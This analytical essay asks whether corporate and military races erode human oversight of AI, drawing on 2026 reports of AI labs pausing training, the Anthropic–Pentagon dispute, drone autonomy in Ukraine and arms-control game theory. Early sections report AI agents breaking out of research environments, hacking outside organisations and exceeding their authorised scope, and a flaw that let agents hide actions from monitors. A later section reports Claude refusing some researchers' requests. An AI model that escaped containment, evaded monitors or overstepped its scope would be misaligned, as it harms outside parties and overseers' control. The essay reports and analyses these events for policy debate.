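In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during badly configured tests, and on 31 August Anthropic announced that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

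OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company set teams of agents to break out of its research environments, and some of them moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses the agents found and resumed training on 1 October. In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

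These decisions go against the premise, because the companies tightened their checks during an intense race, apparently without government orders, and accepted a disadvantage by doing so. According to an AI-assisted summary of a later OpenAI post, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company itself described the pause as a competitive disadvantage.

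Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the ongoing extra computing power needed for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. The race model by Han and colleagues gives an idea of how tempting it would be for a rival to skip such monitoring if that let it work 1.2 times as fast. They assumed that careless teams were 1.5 times as fast. The table shows how the dilemma zone of a short race moves when only that number changes.

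| Speed of a careless team | Risk of a setback at which teams copy carelessness to their own loss |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 33% to 78% |
| 1.2 times | 17% to 72% |
| 1.05 times | 5% to 68% |

Making safety less burdensome hardly helps in this model, because a slightly faster team still takes the whole prize. OpenAI accepted the 20% anyway. Its managers may believe the AI market has room for several winners, or that they would suffer most of the harm from another escape.

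The second explanation is quite plausible, since the pauses all came after accidents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A company whose agents have hacked outsiders faces angry customers, investigators and possibly lawsuits. It has much less reason to stop for a danger that nobody has seen yet, which is the kind of danger that Anthropic's dropped commitment was about.

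The September pause also lasted only eleven days, and a leading company can lose that much time without losing its place. The checks were also worse than OpenAI had assumed. In a review earlier in 2026, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has repaired all the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

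The same summer, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The report would support the premise if true.

### Calls to slow down together

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which asked AI companies to coordinate on slowing their progress. He committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators into its development teams whatever other companies did, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the appeal, according to InfoCom's Greek report *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company, Anthropic and DeepMind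 had already been working on a common safety framework for several weeks, but gave no details.

The leading AI companies' support for a rule that binds them all does not show that they have been racing reluctantly. Companies that cut safety only because they fear each other should welcome such a rule, but a leader might want it for other reasons. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, argued that strict safety standards would help the leading laboratories keep their lead, since those laboratories would write the standards for everyone else.

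Competition law, which is meant to benefit customers, may also keep AI companies from agreeing on precautions. Lawyers warned that an agreement to slow down between the main laboratories could count as an illegal restriction of output. Amodei proposed that the US government consider an exemption, while Lehane thought none was necessary.

President Donald Trump rejected the calls to slow down because he thought China would get ahead. The rival he named was a state, but the slowdown would have restrained companies, which fits the earlier picture of companies competing inside states that compete with each other. Trump's adviser David Sacks also considers the fears of human extinction exaggerated, and anyone who believes that would oppose a slowdown even if China had no AI industry.

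American legislators were less opposed to rules. A bipartisan bill called the FRONTIER Act would make laboratories submit new models to independent evaluators, and senators from both parties were drafting another that would let the commerce secretary test models before release. OpenAI reportedly backed both. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reported that in September the company also asked for international standards to solve collective-action problems, and said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous AI self-improvement until it was safe.

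The 1 December summary describes OpenAI's most specific proposal so far. Laboratories would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and a company would have to show that its safeguards worked before passing each limit. The first check would be on how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI suggests measuring progress with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. It has not decided where to set the first limit or what a company would have to do to pass it.

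### What the Pentagon's rules require

The US Department of Defense's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person does not have to approve every attack. Senior officials must review some autonomous weapons before development and again before use. This review does not cover certain defensive systems that people supervise, such as those that protect ships and bases from attacks too fast for a human to respond to, and the deputy secretary can waive it when there is an urgent military need.

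The directive therefore allowed for speed from the start. The 2023 revision kept its basic standard, although American officials had grown steadily more worried about China over the previous decade. This is modest evidence against the premise, but the word "appropriate" lets the standard loosen in practice without a change in wording.

In his January 2026 AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth describes military AI as a race in which speed wins, and tells officials to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. He directs them to give the armed forces new commercial models within 30 days of public release, and requires contracts for AI services to allow "any lawful use".

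Hegseth cited the race with rivals as a reason for the strategy, so it fits the premise better than the directive does. But he also promised to replace "utopian" ideas about responsible AI with realism and banned models that had undergone what he considered ideological tuning, which has nothing to do with foreign militaries. Impatience with slow procurement would explain much of the rest of the strategy, and officials complained about slow procurement long before AI.

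The memorandum did not repeal Directive 3000.09, but the directive is department policy that a secretary can rewrite, and no American law specifically bans autonomous weapons. If the department later relaxes the directive, a contract that allows any lawful use would give people outside the department no say, whereas a supplier's own limit would still apply.

### Jamming in Ukraine

The enemy's effect on human control is much easier to see in Ukraine. Most small attack drones there depend on a radio link to a pilot, and both armies jam these links, often in the last few hundred metres before the target. Engineers responded with software that locks on to a target the pilot has chosen and steers the drone to it after the link fails.

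Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army would need between one and two drones per hit instead of nearly seven. In July 2025 the drone software company Auterion announced that it would send 33,000 guidance kits to Ukraine under a Pentagon contract, a small number compared with the two million or more drones that Ukrainian officials said the country made in 2024.

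In this case people did give up a check. The pilot still picks the target but can no longer call off the attack once the link is lost. People gave up that check because of a rival, and the advantage they gained was large and measurable. Guidance software also makes the work easier for poorly trained pilots, so convenience explains part of its appeal, but most of its value comes from working despite the jamming.

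The war in Ukraine also shows that competitive pressure need not favour less human control. Both armies fly drones that a pilot steers all the way to the target through a fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot affect. The cable adds weight and can snag or break, but jamming favoured any drone that could operate without radio, and a drone under full human control met that requirement as well as an autonomous one did.

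### What rival states have agreed

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the leaders of the two countries had said so together. In Hendrycks and colleagues' story of a flash war, officials hand this decision to AI. Biden and Xi affirmed a check that they should be giving up if competition erodes oversight as the selection argument assumes.

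The statement required little of either government, however. It didn't define human control or provide for inspections, and neither government was known to be planning to automate the decision. It also didn't cover the computers that detect an attack and advise on a response, so an officer could retain formal control while relying on an AI system for everything he knows about the attack. Russia, which has more nuclear warheads than China, did not take part.

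Talks on conventional weapons have gone more slowly. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts had until the treaty's review conference in November 2026 to agree on the elements of a new instrument. The group decides by consensus, so any one state can block an agreement. No treaty yet limits autonomous weapons specifically.

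In the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, 166 countries voted in December 2024 to hold further talks on autonomous weapons, and three, including Russia, voted against. The United States joined the opponents the following year. Some of the states with the most to gain from these weapons are therefore resisting limits, as the premise predicts. But governments often resist new treaties, and Russia and the United States both argue that existing laws of war are enough. They have also refused to add a new check rather than removed an existing one.

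### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon connects the corporate and military races because it concerns a company's limits on how armed forces may use its AI. American forces were already using Claude in classified systems in early 2026. They reportedly used it in the January operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian summary of reports by Reuters and Al Jazeera. In February, Hegseth asked Anthropic to remove its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the company refused.

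On 3 March Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The label normally applies to companies with ties to foreign adversaries. The Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's military contracts and barred its other contractors from using the company's technology in Pentagon work. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time, and Altman said the agreement reflected the principles of no domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force.

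The two courts that heard the case disagreed about the Pentagon's motives. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down the designation made under one of the laws. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that she found it was unlawful retaliation. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements on AI safety.

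The appeals court decided that the second law requires no hostile intent, though the dissenting judge disagreed. It did not find that Anthropic meant any harm. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the government's evidence included Claude's refusal to help some researchers at one agency, and Anthropic's objection that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that soldiers might die if the model refused to cooperate during a battle. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery.

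Both sides could say they were defending human control, but they disagree about which people should oversee the AI. Anthropic wanted to keep people involved in decisions to kill. The Pentagon wanted its commanders to control the tools they use, and an AI that refuses a lawful order takes away some of that control. A private company's veto over military operations is an odd safeguard in a democracy, where elected governments are supposed to command the army. But a limit on fully autonomous weapons would preserve a check that the Pentagon could otherwise remove on its own.

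The Pentagon and Anthropic also describe the limits differently. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complained on television on 20 November that Anthropic forbids the use of its software for battlefield management and weapons development. That would cover far more than autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the two limits the company says it insisted on.

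The dispute is weaker evidence that military competition erodes oversight than it first appears. The Pentagon tried to remove a limit on autonomous weapons, and its January strategy had already presented AI as a race. But in court its case rested on whether its supplier was reliable, an argument that would be just as strong without competition from China. Lin found that the government had wanted to make a public example of the company, which suggests a political motive. Any large customer's wish to set its own terms would also explain the dispute almost as well as military competition does.

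This episode is better evidence about selection. Hendrycks expects buyers to prefer AI systems with fewer side constraints, and here a very powerful buyer explicitly rejected a supplier because of its constraints. But the same buyer found the product hard to give up. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that American forces used Anthropic's models to support operations in the war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed.

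Losing the Pentagon as a customer did not eliminate Anthropic either. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, though no court has confirmed that figure. On 19 November it raised $81.3 billion on the Nasdaq, the most any company has raised in a listing. A company with plenty of other customers can evidently survive refusing the Pentagon, but a smaller one that depends on military contracts probably could not. The AI offered to armies may therefore come to have fewer limits, even if most companies would prefer to keep them.

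In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, before the court had decided, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

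The outcome matters to other AI companies because, under the ruling as it stands, a designated supplier risks losing business with every firm that sells to the Pentagon, as well as with the Pentagon itself. The department can order those firms to remove the supplier's products from their military work. This makes it harder for a company to stand by its principles than if it risked losing only the Pentagon as a customer.

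## Whether military racing is the sharpest case

The Pentagon's power to punish a supplier that insists on limits encourages the view that the process Hendrycks describes is sharpest in military competition. "Sharpest" could mean that rivalry between armies creates stronger pressure to drop human checks than rivalry between companies does, that the harm is worse when an army's control fails, or that people have weaker means of restraining armies than of restraining companies.

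A writer can be right about one of these and wrong about another. Pressure, harm and restraint can also vary a great deal from one check to another, as these rough ratings show:

| Human check | Pressure to drop it | Harm if control fails | Means of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading advertisements before publication | Strong | Usually small | Strong, since one law can bind every advertiser |
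| Keeping a radio link that lets a pilot call off a drone | Strong under jamming | Mostly near the target | Weak during a war |
| An officer's approval of nuclear retaliation | Apparently weak so far | Catastrophic | Weak, since rivals cannot inspect it |

The drone check resembles the advertising check in how strong the pressure is and the nuclear check in how weak the restraint is. A general statement about "military racing" is therefore likely to be wrong about either the drone check or the nuclear check.

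### Six differences between companies and armies

| Factor | Companies | Armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Size of loss | Bankruptcy | Defeat, though the state usually survives |
| Tempo | Steady, with a few very fast markets | Long quiet periods, then minutes or seconds |
| How often results come back | Daily | Rarely, except in a long war |
| Who bears the harm | Mostly outsiders | Soldiers and civilians on every side |
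| Authority above the competitors | A government, within one country | None that can compel a great power |
| Whether rivals can verify restraint | Often, through inspectors, auditors and lawsuits | Seldom, especially for software |

Armies are usually thought to face more pressure than companies to drop checks on AI because they have more to lose. Defeat can mean occupation, or death for the leaders who kept a check, whereas the owners of a bankrupt company can start another. But the pressure also depends on how likely the loss is. Suppose managers think keeping a check has a 20% chance each year of ruining their company, and generals in peacetime think it has a 0.5% chance each year of making them lose a war. The generals are then under as much pressure as the managers only if they think defeat is 40 times as bad as the managers think bankruptcy is.

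They may well think so. If war breaks out and the generals' estimate rises to 20%, the pressure on them becomes 40 times as strong as it was in peacetime, while the pressure on the managers stays about the same from year to year. A comparison that shows companies under more pressure in peacetime can therefore reverse during a war.

Armies also learn less often whether a check reduces their chance of success. Suppose that dropping a check raises that chance from 50% to 55%. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 1,600 attempts with the check and 1,600 without it to detect the difference reliably. An online advertiser can make that many attempts in a day, and a drone force can during a long war, but no country will fight enough nuclear wars to make the comparison. A text in The Republic of Agora (2025) describes war as a swift but harsh teacher whose lessons too often come from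 the adversary. It adds that the US Department of Defense cannot yet assume that it can predict what AI will do in battle.

This scarcity of results lowers the pressure, because generals who cannot show that unsupervised systems win will find it harder to persuade colleagues who want to keep a check on them. It also raises the potential harm, because a fault that would come to light within a day in a commercial product can stay hidden until a war begins. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an OpenAI experiment in which a coding mistake reversed the signal that rewarded a model for uplifting text. Overnight, the model began to produce hateful and sexually explicit text, and the fault was obvious to anyone who read the output.

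They contrast this kind of error with a flaw in KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than people do. The flaw went unnoticed until researchers deliberately attacked the program, after which amateurs could beat it consistently. An enemy would search a weapon for flaws like KataGo's, and would have good reason to keep them secret until the fighting started.

Commanders want to protect their own soldiers, but Hendrycks and colleagues point out that automation may also help them escape responsibility for war crimes, since they can blame an unlawful killing on a malfunction. Air Canada tried a similar defence in a 2024 Canadian tribunal case, arguing that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own wrong answer about fares. The tribunal ordered the airline to compensate the customer anyway, but generals on the winning side of a war seldom have to appear before a tribunal.

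Armed forces have also taken risks that endangered everyone else. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, a scientist on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, calculated that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, thought the calculation was probably wrong, but the team debated it until the day of the test. The people at risk could not object because the project was secret.

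### How much time people have to decide

Speed is the best reason to think that war crowds out human judgement. A missile that flies just above the sea may come into a ship's view less than 30 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second it arrives in about 90 seconds, and at 900 metres per second in about 30. A crew that has to identify the missile and discuss it may run out of time, which is why the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons makes an exception for such defences. Few managers face similar time pressure, since an advertisement can wait an hour for approval without serious harm to the company.

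An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, but this short warning need not force a quick decision. A country whose nuclear submarines would survive an attack can wait until it is certain it has been attacked, because it can still retaliate the next day. The pressure to automate nuclear retaliation therefore depends on how vulnerable a government believes its weapons are.

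AI could increase that vulnerability. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe how it might help an attacker locate submarines and missiles. They also cite Michael Horowitz's "When Speed Kills" (2019) on the danger that autonomous weapons could knock out command centres or nuclear weapons especially quickly. A government that feared this would have to treat ambiguous signals as possible attacks more often, even if the enemy couldn't find its submarines.

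Computers trade shares in microseconds, faster than any battle moves, so speed alone does not separate business from war. The defence analyst Paul Scharre, writing in Foreign Policy (2018), noted that regulators responded to flash crashes by installing circuit breakers, which stop trading in a share when its price moves too quickly, and that battlefields have nothing like them. A circuit breaker works because it stops every trader at the same moment, whereas if one army pauses, its enemy can go on firing. Armies, unlike traders, have no authority above them that can slow everyone down at once.

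### What secrecy hides

In "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. When those states respond with steps of their own, every state may end up in more danger. Some defences, such as fortresses, alarm few neighbours because they cannot be used to invade. Jervis thought the dilemma was worst when attack is easier than defence and when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

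Rivals have great difficulty seeing whether a weapon needs human approval. A drone that waits for an officer's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and the difference may be a single software setting. A general who keeps the approval step therefore cannot easily reassure the enemy, while one who drops it can expect to go undetected. Horowitz's "When Speed Kills" also treats the difficulty of seeing how autonomous weapons are programmed as a source of uncertainty between rivals that own them.

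Secrecy can also hide a military's corner-cutting from its own government. Hendrycks and colleagues repeat a claim by Bruce Blair, a former nuclear launch officer, that until 1977 the US Air Force set the codes that unlocked its intercontinental missiles to eight zeros. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, officers kept a safeguard in name but removed it in practice. Decades later, outsiders still cannot easily settle the matter. University researchers exposed Volkswagen's secret cheating by testing its cars on the road, but independent researchers cannot test a nuclear command system.

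Richard Danzig, the former Secretary of the Navy, argued in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018) that superiority over an enemy is not the same as security. Drawing on the history of nuclear weapons, aviation and computers, he warned that complex and opaque technologies bring accidents, unforeseen interactions and sabotage even to the side that is ahead. Criminals and foreign spies attack companies too, but an army has to assume that a capable enemy is always trying to corrupt its systems. A commander who takes sabotage seriously therefore has a selfish reason to keep a person involved who can notice when something is wrong.

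### What commanders want

Commanders want weapons that obey, which counts against the idea that armies will simply hand control to AI. The political scientist Peter Feaver described the requirement for nuclear weapons as an "always/never" problem, because they should always work when leaders order their use and never work otherwise. A human check helps prevent unauthorized use, but it can also stop the weapons from working when leaders order their use. If Blair's story is true, the officers who set the codes to zeros cared more about ensuring that the weapons would work than about preventing unauthorized use.

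The wish for obedience therefore protects people from an AI weapon that attacks without orders, but much less from commanders who remove a check because it might delay an order. A weapon that fires as soon as its commander tells it to is obedient, but leaves no time for anyone to notice a mistaken order.

Some military organisations manage dangerous technology very well. Hendrycks and colleagues list aircraft carriers alongside nuclear reactors and air traffic control as hazardous operations that avoid catastrophe. They credit this partly to a culture in which staff treat safety as a goal and can raise concerns without fear of punishment. Navies compete fiercely, so rivalry does not always erode care. But carrier crews practise constantly with real aircraft and see their mistakes at once, which people in charge of nuclear retaliation cannot do.

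Slow procurement also protects some checks, because an army that takes years to buy a system cannot give up supervision as quickly as a company that changes its software overnight. According to *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, the American "third offset", a strategy to stay ahead of rivals through new technology, seeks AI and autonomy along with "more timely decision-making". The United States announced it in 2014, and its directive on autonomous weapons still required human judgement in 2023. Once an army owns a system, however, removing an approval step may take only a software update.

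Armies also do not always wait for evidence before they buy. The introduction to *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a collection of essays, reports that hype about new technology influences decisions to test and field weapons before any crisis begins. Executives also buy AI because of hype, but they soon learn from their sales figures whether it was a mistake.

### Whether there is a race to win

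The military version of the argument is most convincing if the loser of the race loses everything. Scharre argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race. The $1.3 billion a year that Hendrycks reports for the Pentagon's AI research was less than 0.2% of the American defence budget. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, describes the contest as mainly commercial, driven by profit, with revenue and market share as the most reliable measures of success. It also stresses that the leading companies are not building weapons, but this is less reassuring now that American forces use commercial models in their operations.

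An army can remove a human check at almost no cost, so small budgets don't settle the question. Scharre still worried about the loss of human control, faster warfare, and rivals who cut corners on testing because they believe they are in a race. He had made the last point more forcefully in Foreign Affairs (2019), arguing that the real danger for each country is that the perception of a race will rush everyone into using unsafe AI. He added that, in their desire to win, countries endanger themselves as much as their opponents.

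Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum criticise the more ambitious idea of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that at least matches the most competent people in every cognitive field. Supporters of this race believe that the first state to control AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt this. If each generation of AI is only a little better than the last, a state may need to be many generations ahead to dominate its rivals, and the rivals could prevent such a lead by stealing its models or sabotaging its data centres.

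They accept that a very rapid burst of AI self-improvement might open a large gap between states. But it would also make the leading state more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case it could not use the AI to dominate anybody. This is a good reply to people who want to race, but it does little to reassure everyone else.

To show how this changes the incentives, they give two states simple payoffs, where a higher number is better:

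| | Both refrain | One state races alone | The state that refrains while the other races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Final view of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

With the payoffs in the upper row, each state does better by racing, whether or not the other races. With the lower-row payoffs, a state does best if both refrain, and it has a reason to race only if it expects the other to. Game theorists call the second situation a trust dilemma or stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a hare. Jervis used the same story to explain why states that all prefer peace may still fail to cooperate.

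The final view depends heavily on how much the two states gain from cooperating. In an intermediate version, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for racing alone to 3 and the payoff when both race to 1, but leave the payoff for joint restraint at 3. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice, but with these payoffs a state never does worse by racing, and does better if its rival races. Restraint becomes clearly attractive only when they raise the payoff for joint restraint to 5, mainly because they expect benefits from cooperation and deterrence.

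They also argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing fairly little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and companies were publishing many of their models. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025), which found that neither public statements nor the available evidence on investment supported the claim that China was racing to AGI. He considers talk of a race harmful because it creates mistrust and makes cooperation harder. Public evidence could miss a secret programme, and Hegseth's strategy of January 2026 has since made the language of racing official in the United States. That language does not prove that a race exists, though by Ó hÉigeartaigh's account it could help start one.

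These criticisms weaken the military version of the selection argument more than the corporate one. Hendrycks's wartime gamble makes sense only if dropping a check brings a very large advantage, which the critics doubt. Companies can drive each other out through small advantages that add up, without a decisive win. A company that grows 10% faster than its rival every year doubles its size relative to that rival in about seven years.

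Scharre's point about perception makes this less reassuring, because militaries can fear falling behind even when there is no real race. Companies can also race because of false hopes, but if dropping their checks saves them nothing, they are more likely to notice than generals are in peacetime.

### Which remedies work for both

If the difference between corporate and military racing mattered little, the same remedies should work about equally well for both. Hendrycks and colleagues propose safety regulation, human oversight of important decisions, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI, along with smaller measures such as records of training data and AI for defence against cyberattacks. Hendrycks had earlier proposed safeguards inside AI systems and institutions among those systems.

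| Remedy | Between companies | Between armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Safety regulation | One law can bind every rival in a country | A government can bind its own army but not the enemy's |
| Human oversight | Inspectors and courts can demand records | Rivals can promise it but seldom check it |
| International coordination | Necessary when rivals are in different countries | Necessary in nearly every case |
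| Public control of general-purpose AI | Can end the commercial race at home | Helps if rival states share control |
| A conscience inside the AI | Can block fraud or deception | Must tell lawful attacks from unlawful ones |
| Institutions among AIs | Can work under the protection of the law | Would require trust in the enemy's systems |

Regulation works on companies because it can require a company and its rivals to develop the same safety measure before they sell their products. Hendrycks and colleagues want rules that reward higher safety standards rather than better lawyers, and regulators who do not rely on large companies for their expertise. A government can regulate its own army just as firmly, but its rules do not bind the enemy, so the army still bears whatever disadvantage they create.

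States therefore need agreements, and Hendrycks and colleagues say the most effective ones would have strong means of verification and enforcement. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles while each other's inspectors watched. The treaty still collapsed in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of building a forbidden missile. Inspectors had been able to count the weapons for years, but no authority could compel the two sides to settle the dispute.

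Rules requiring human checks are harder to verify than limits on missiles. The Arms Control Association's *Reducing Strategic Risks of Advanced Computing Technologies* explains that agreements can define and control hardware fairly easily, while software often has no physical form to track. Inspectors might confirm that an officer sits at the console, but the government could later install a different program.

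Limits on building powerful AI may be easier to verify than limits on using it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that the most advanced models may continue to need large computing clusters, which are relatively easy to monitor. They add that better algorithms could make this monitoring less effective, and that inspections can reveal secrets to the inspectors. Private companies run many of the largest clusters, so an agreement to limit building powerful AI would restrain the corporate race as much as the race between states.

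Whether inspections are enough depends on what the rivals want. With the final payoffs in the table above, a state should refrain if it thinks the chance that its rival will refrain too is more than one in three. Suppose it starts by putting that chance at 25%, and inspectors who would catch a cheat only half the time find nothing. Its estimate should rise to 40%, so it should refrain. These payoffs only rank the outcomes, so the exact threshold means little. But with the payoffs of those who favour racing, even perfect inspections would fail, because a state that was certain its rival was holding back would still gain most by racing.

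In the earlier example of two equal armies, inspections alone make a difference only if the commanders think that loss of control is between 5 and 5.5 times as bad as defeat. Below that range, each army gains by dropping its check even when it knows that the enemy has kept one, so inspections would fail without a penalty for cheating. Above it, both armies keep their checks anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that few concrete proposals for enforcement exist, and mention severe economic sanctions as a starting point. A regulator, by contrast, can fine a company or withdraw its licence.

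In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have since proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which states deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. The same conduct between companies would be a crime. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear that, if the projects became hard to hack, the threat would depend on missile strikes against data centres and could lead to nuclear war.

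Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control under such threats as "Mid", lower than in a government or corporate race, but the risk of war as "High". They also point out that security at AI projects would have to strike a difficult balance, strong enough to keep models away from terrorists but weak enough for rival states to see and sabotage the work.

Public control of AI development could be international or national. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that countries might develop advanced AI together, much as they share the particle physics laboratory CERN. That would remove the rivalry between the participating states as well as between their companies. If a single country took over its own laboratories, it would end the commercial race at home but might speed up the race with other countries. Barnett and Scher say an American national project could impose safeguards centrally, but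 they still rate its risk of losing control as high as that of the private race.

The remedies that work inside AI systems, or among them, also suit companies better than militaries. An artificial conscience could stop a sales agent from lying to customers. In a weapon, it would have to distinguish a lawful attack from a war crime, and commanders would resist any module that might block a lawful order. Hendrycks admits that the AI Leviathan would be useless against an AI stronger than all the others combined. Even without such an AI, an army's systems would have to answer to a coalition that might include the enemy's systems, which generals would not accept during a war.

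The same-pressure reading is still partly right, even though the remedies for the two races differ. A manager and a commander can both drop a check because a rival has dropped one or might do so soon. But the distinction between the races matters to anyone choosing a remedy. The pressure itself also differs, because a government can relieve much of the pressure on companies by binding them all to the same rules, and nobody can do that for armies at war.

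Still, restraint depends on whether one authority governs the competitors, which does not exactly match the division between business and war. An army and an air force that compete for the same budget answer to one defence ministry, which can order both to keep their human checks. American and Chinese AI laboratories are companies, but no regulator governs them all, so restraining them, like restraining rival countries' militaries, would need an agreement between governments. Inspectors might find an agreement on AI laboratories easier to verify than a promise to keep human checks on weapons, because a large data centre is harder to hide than a change in a weapon's software.
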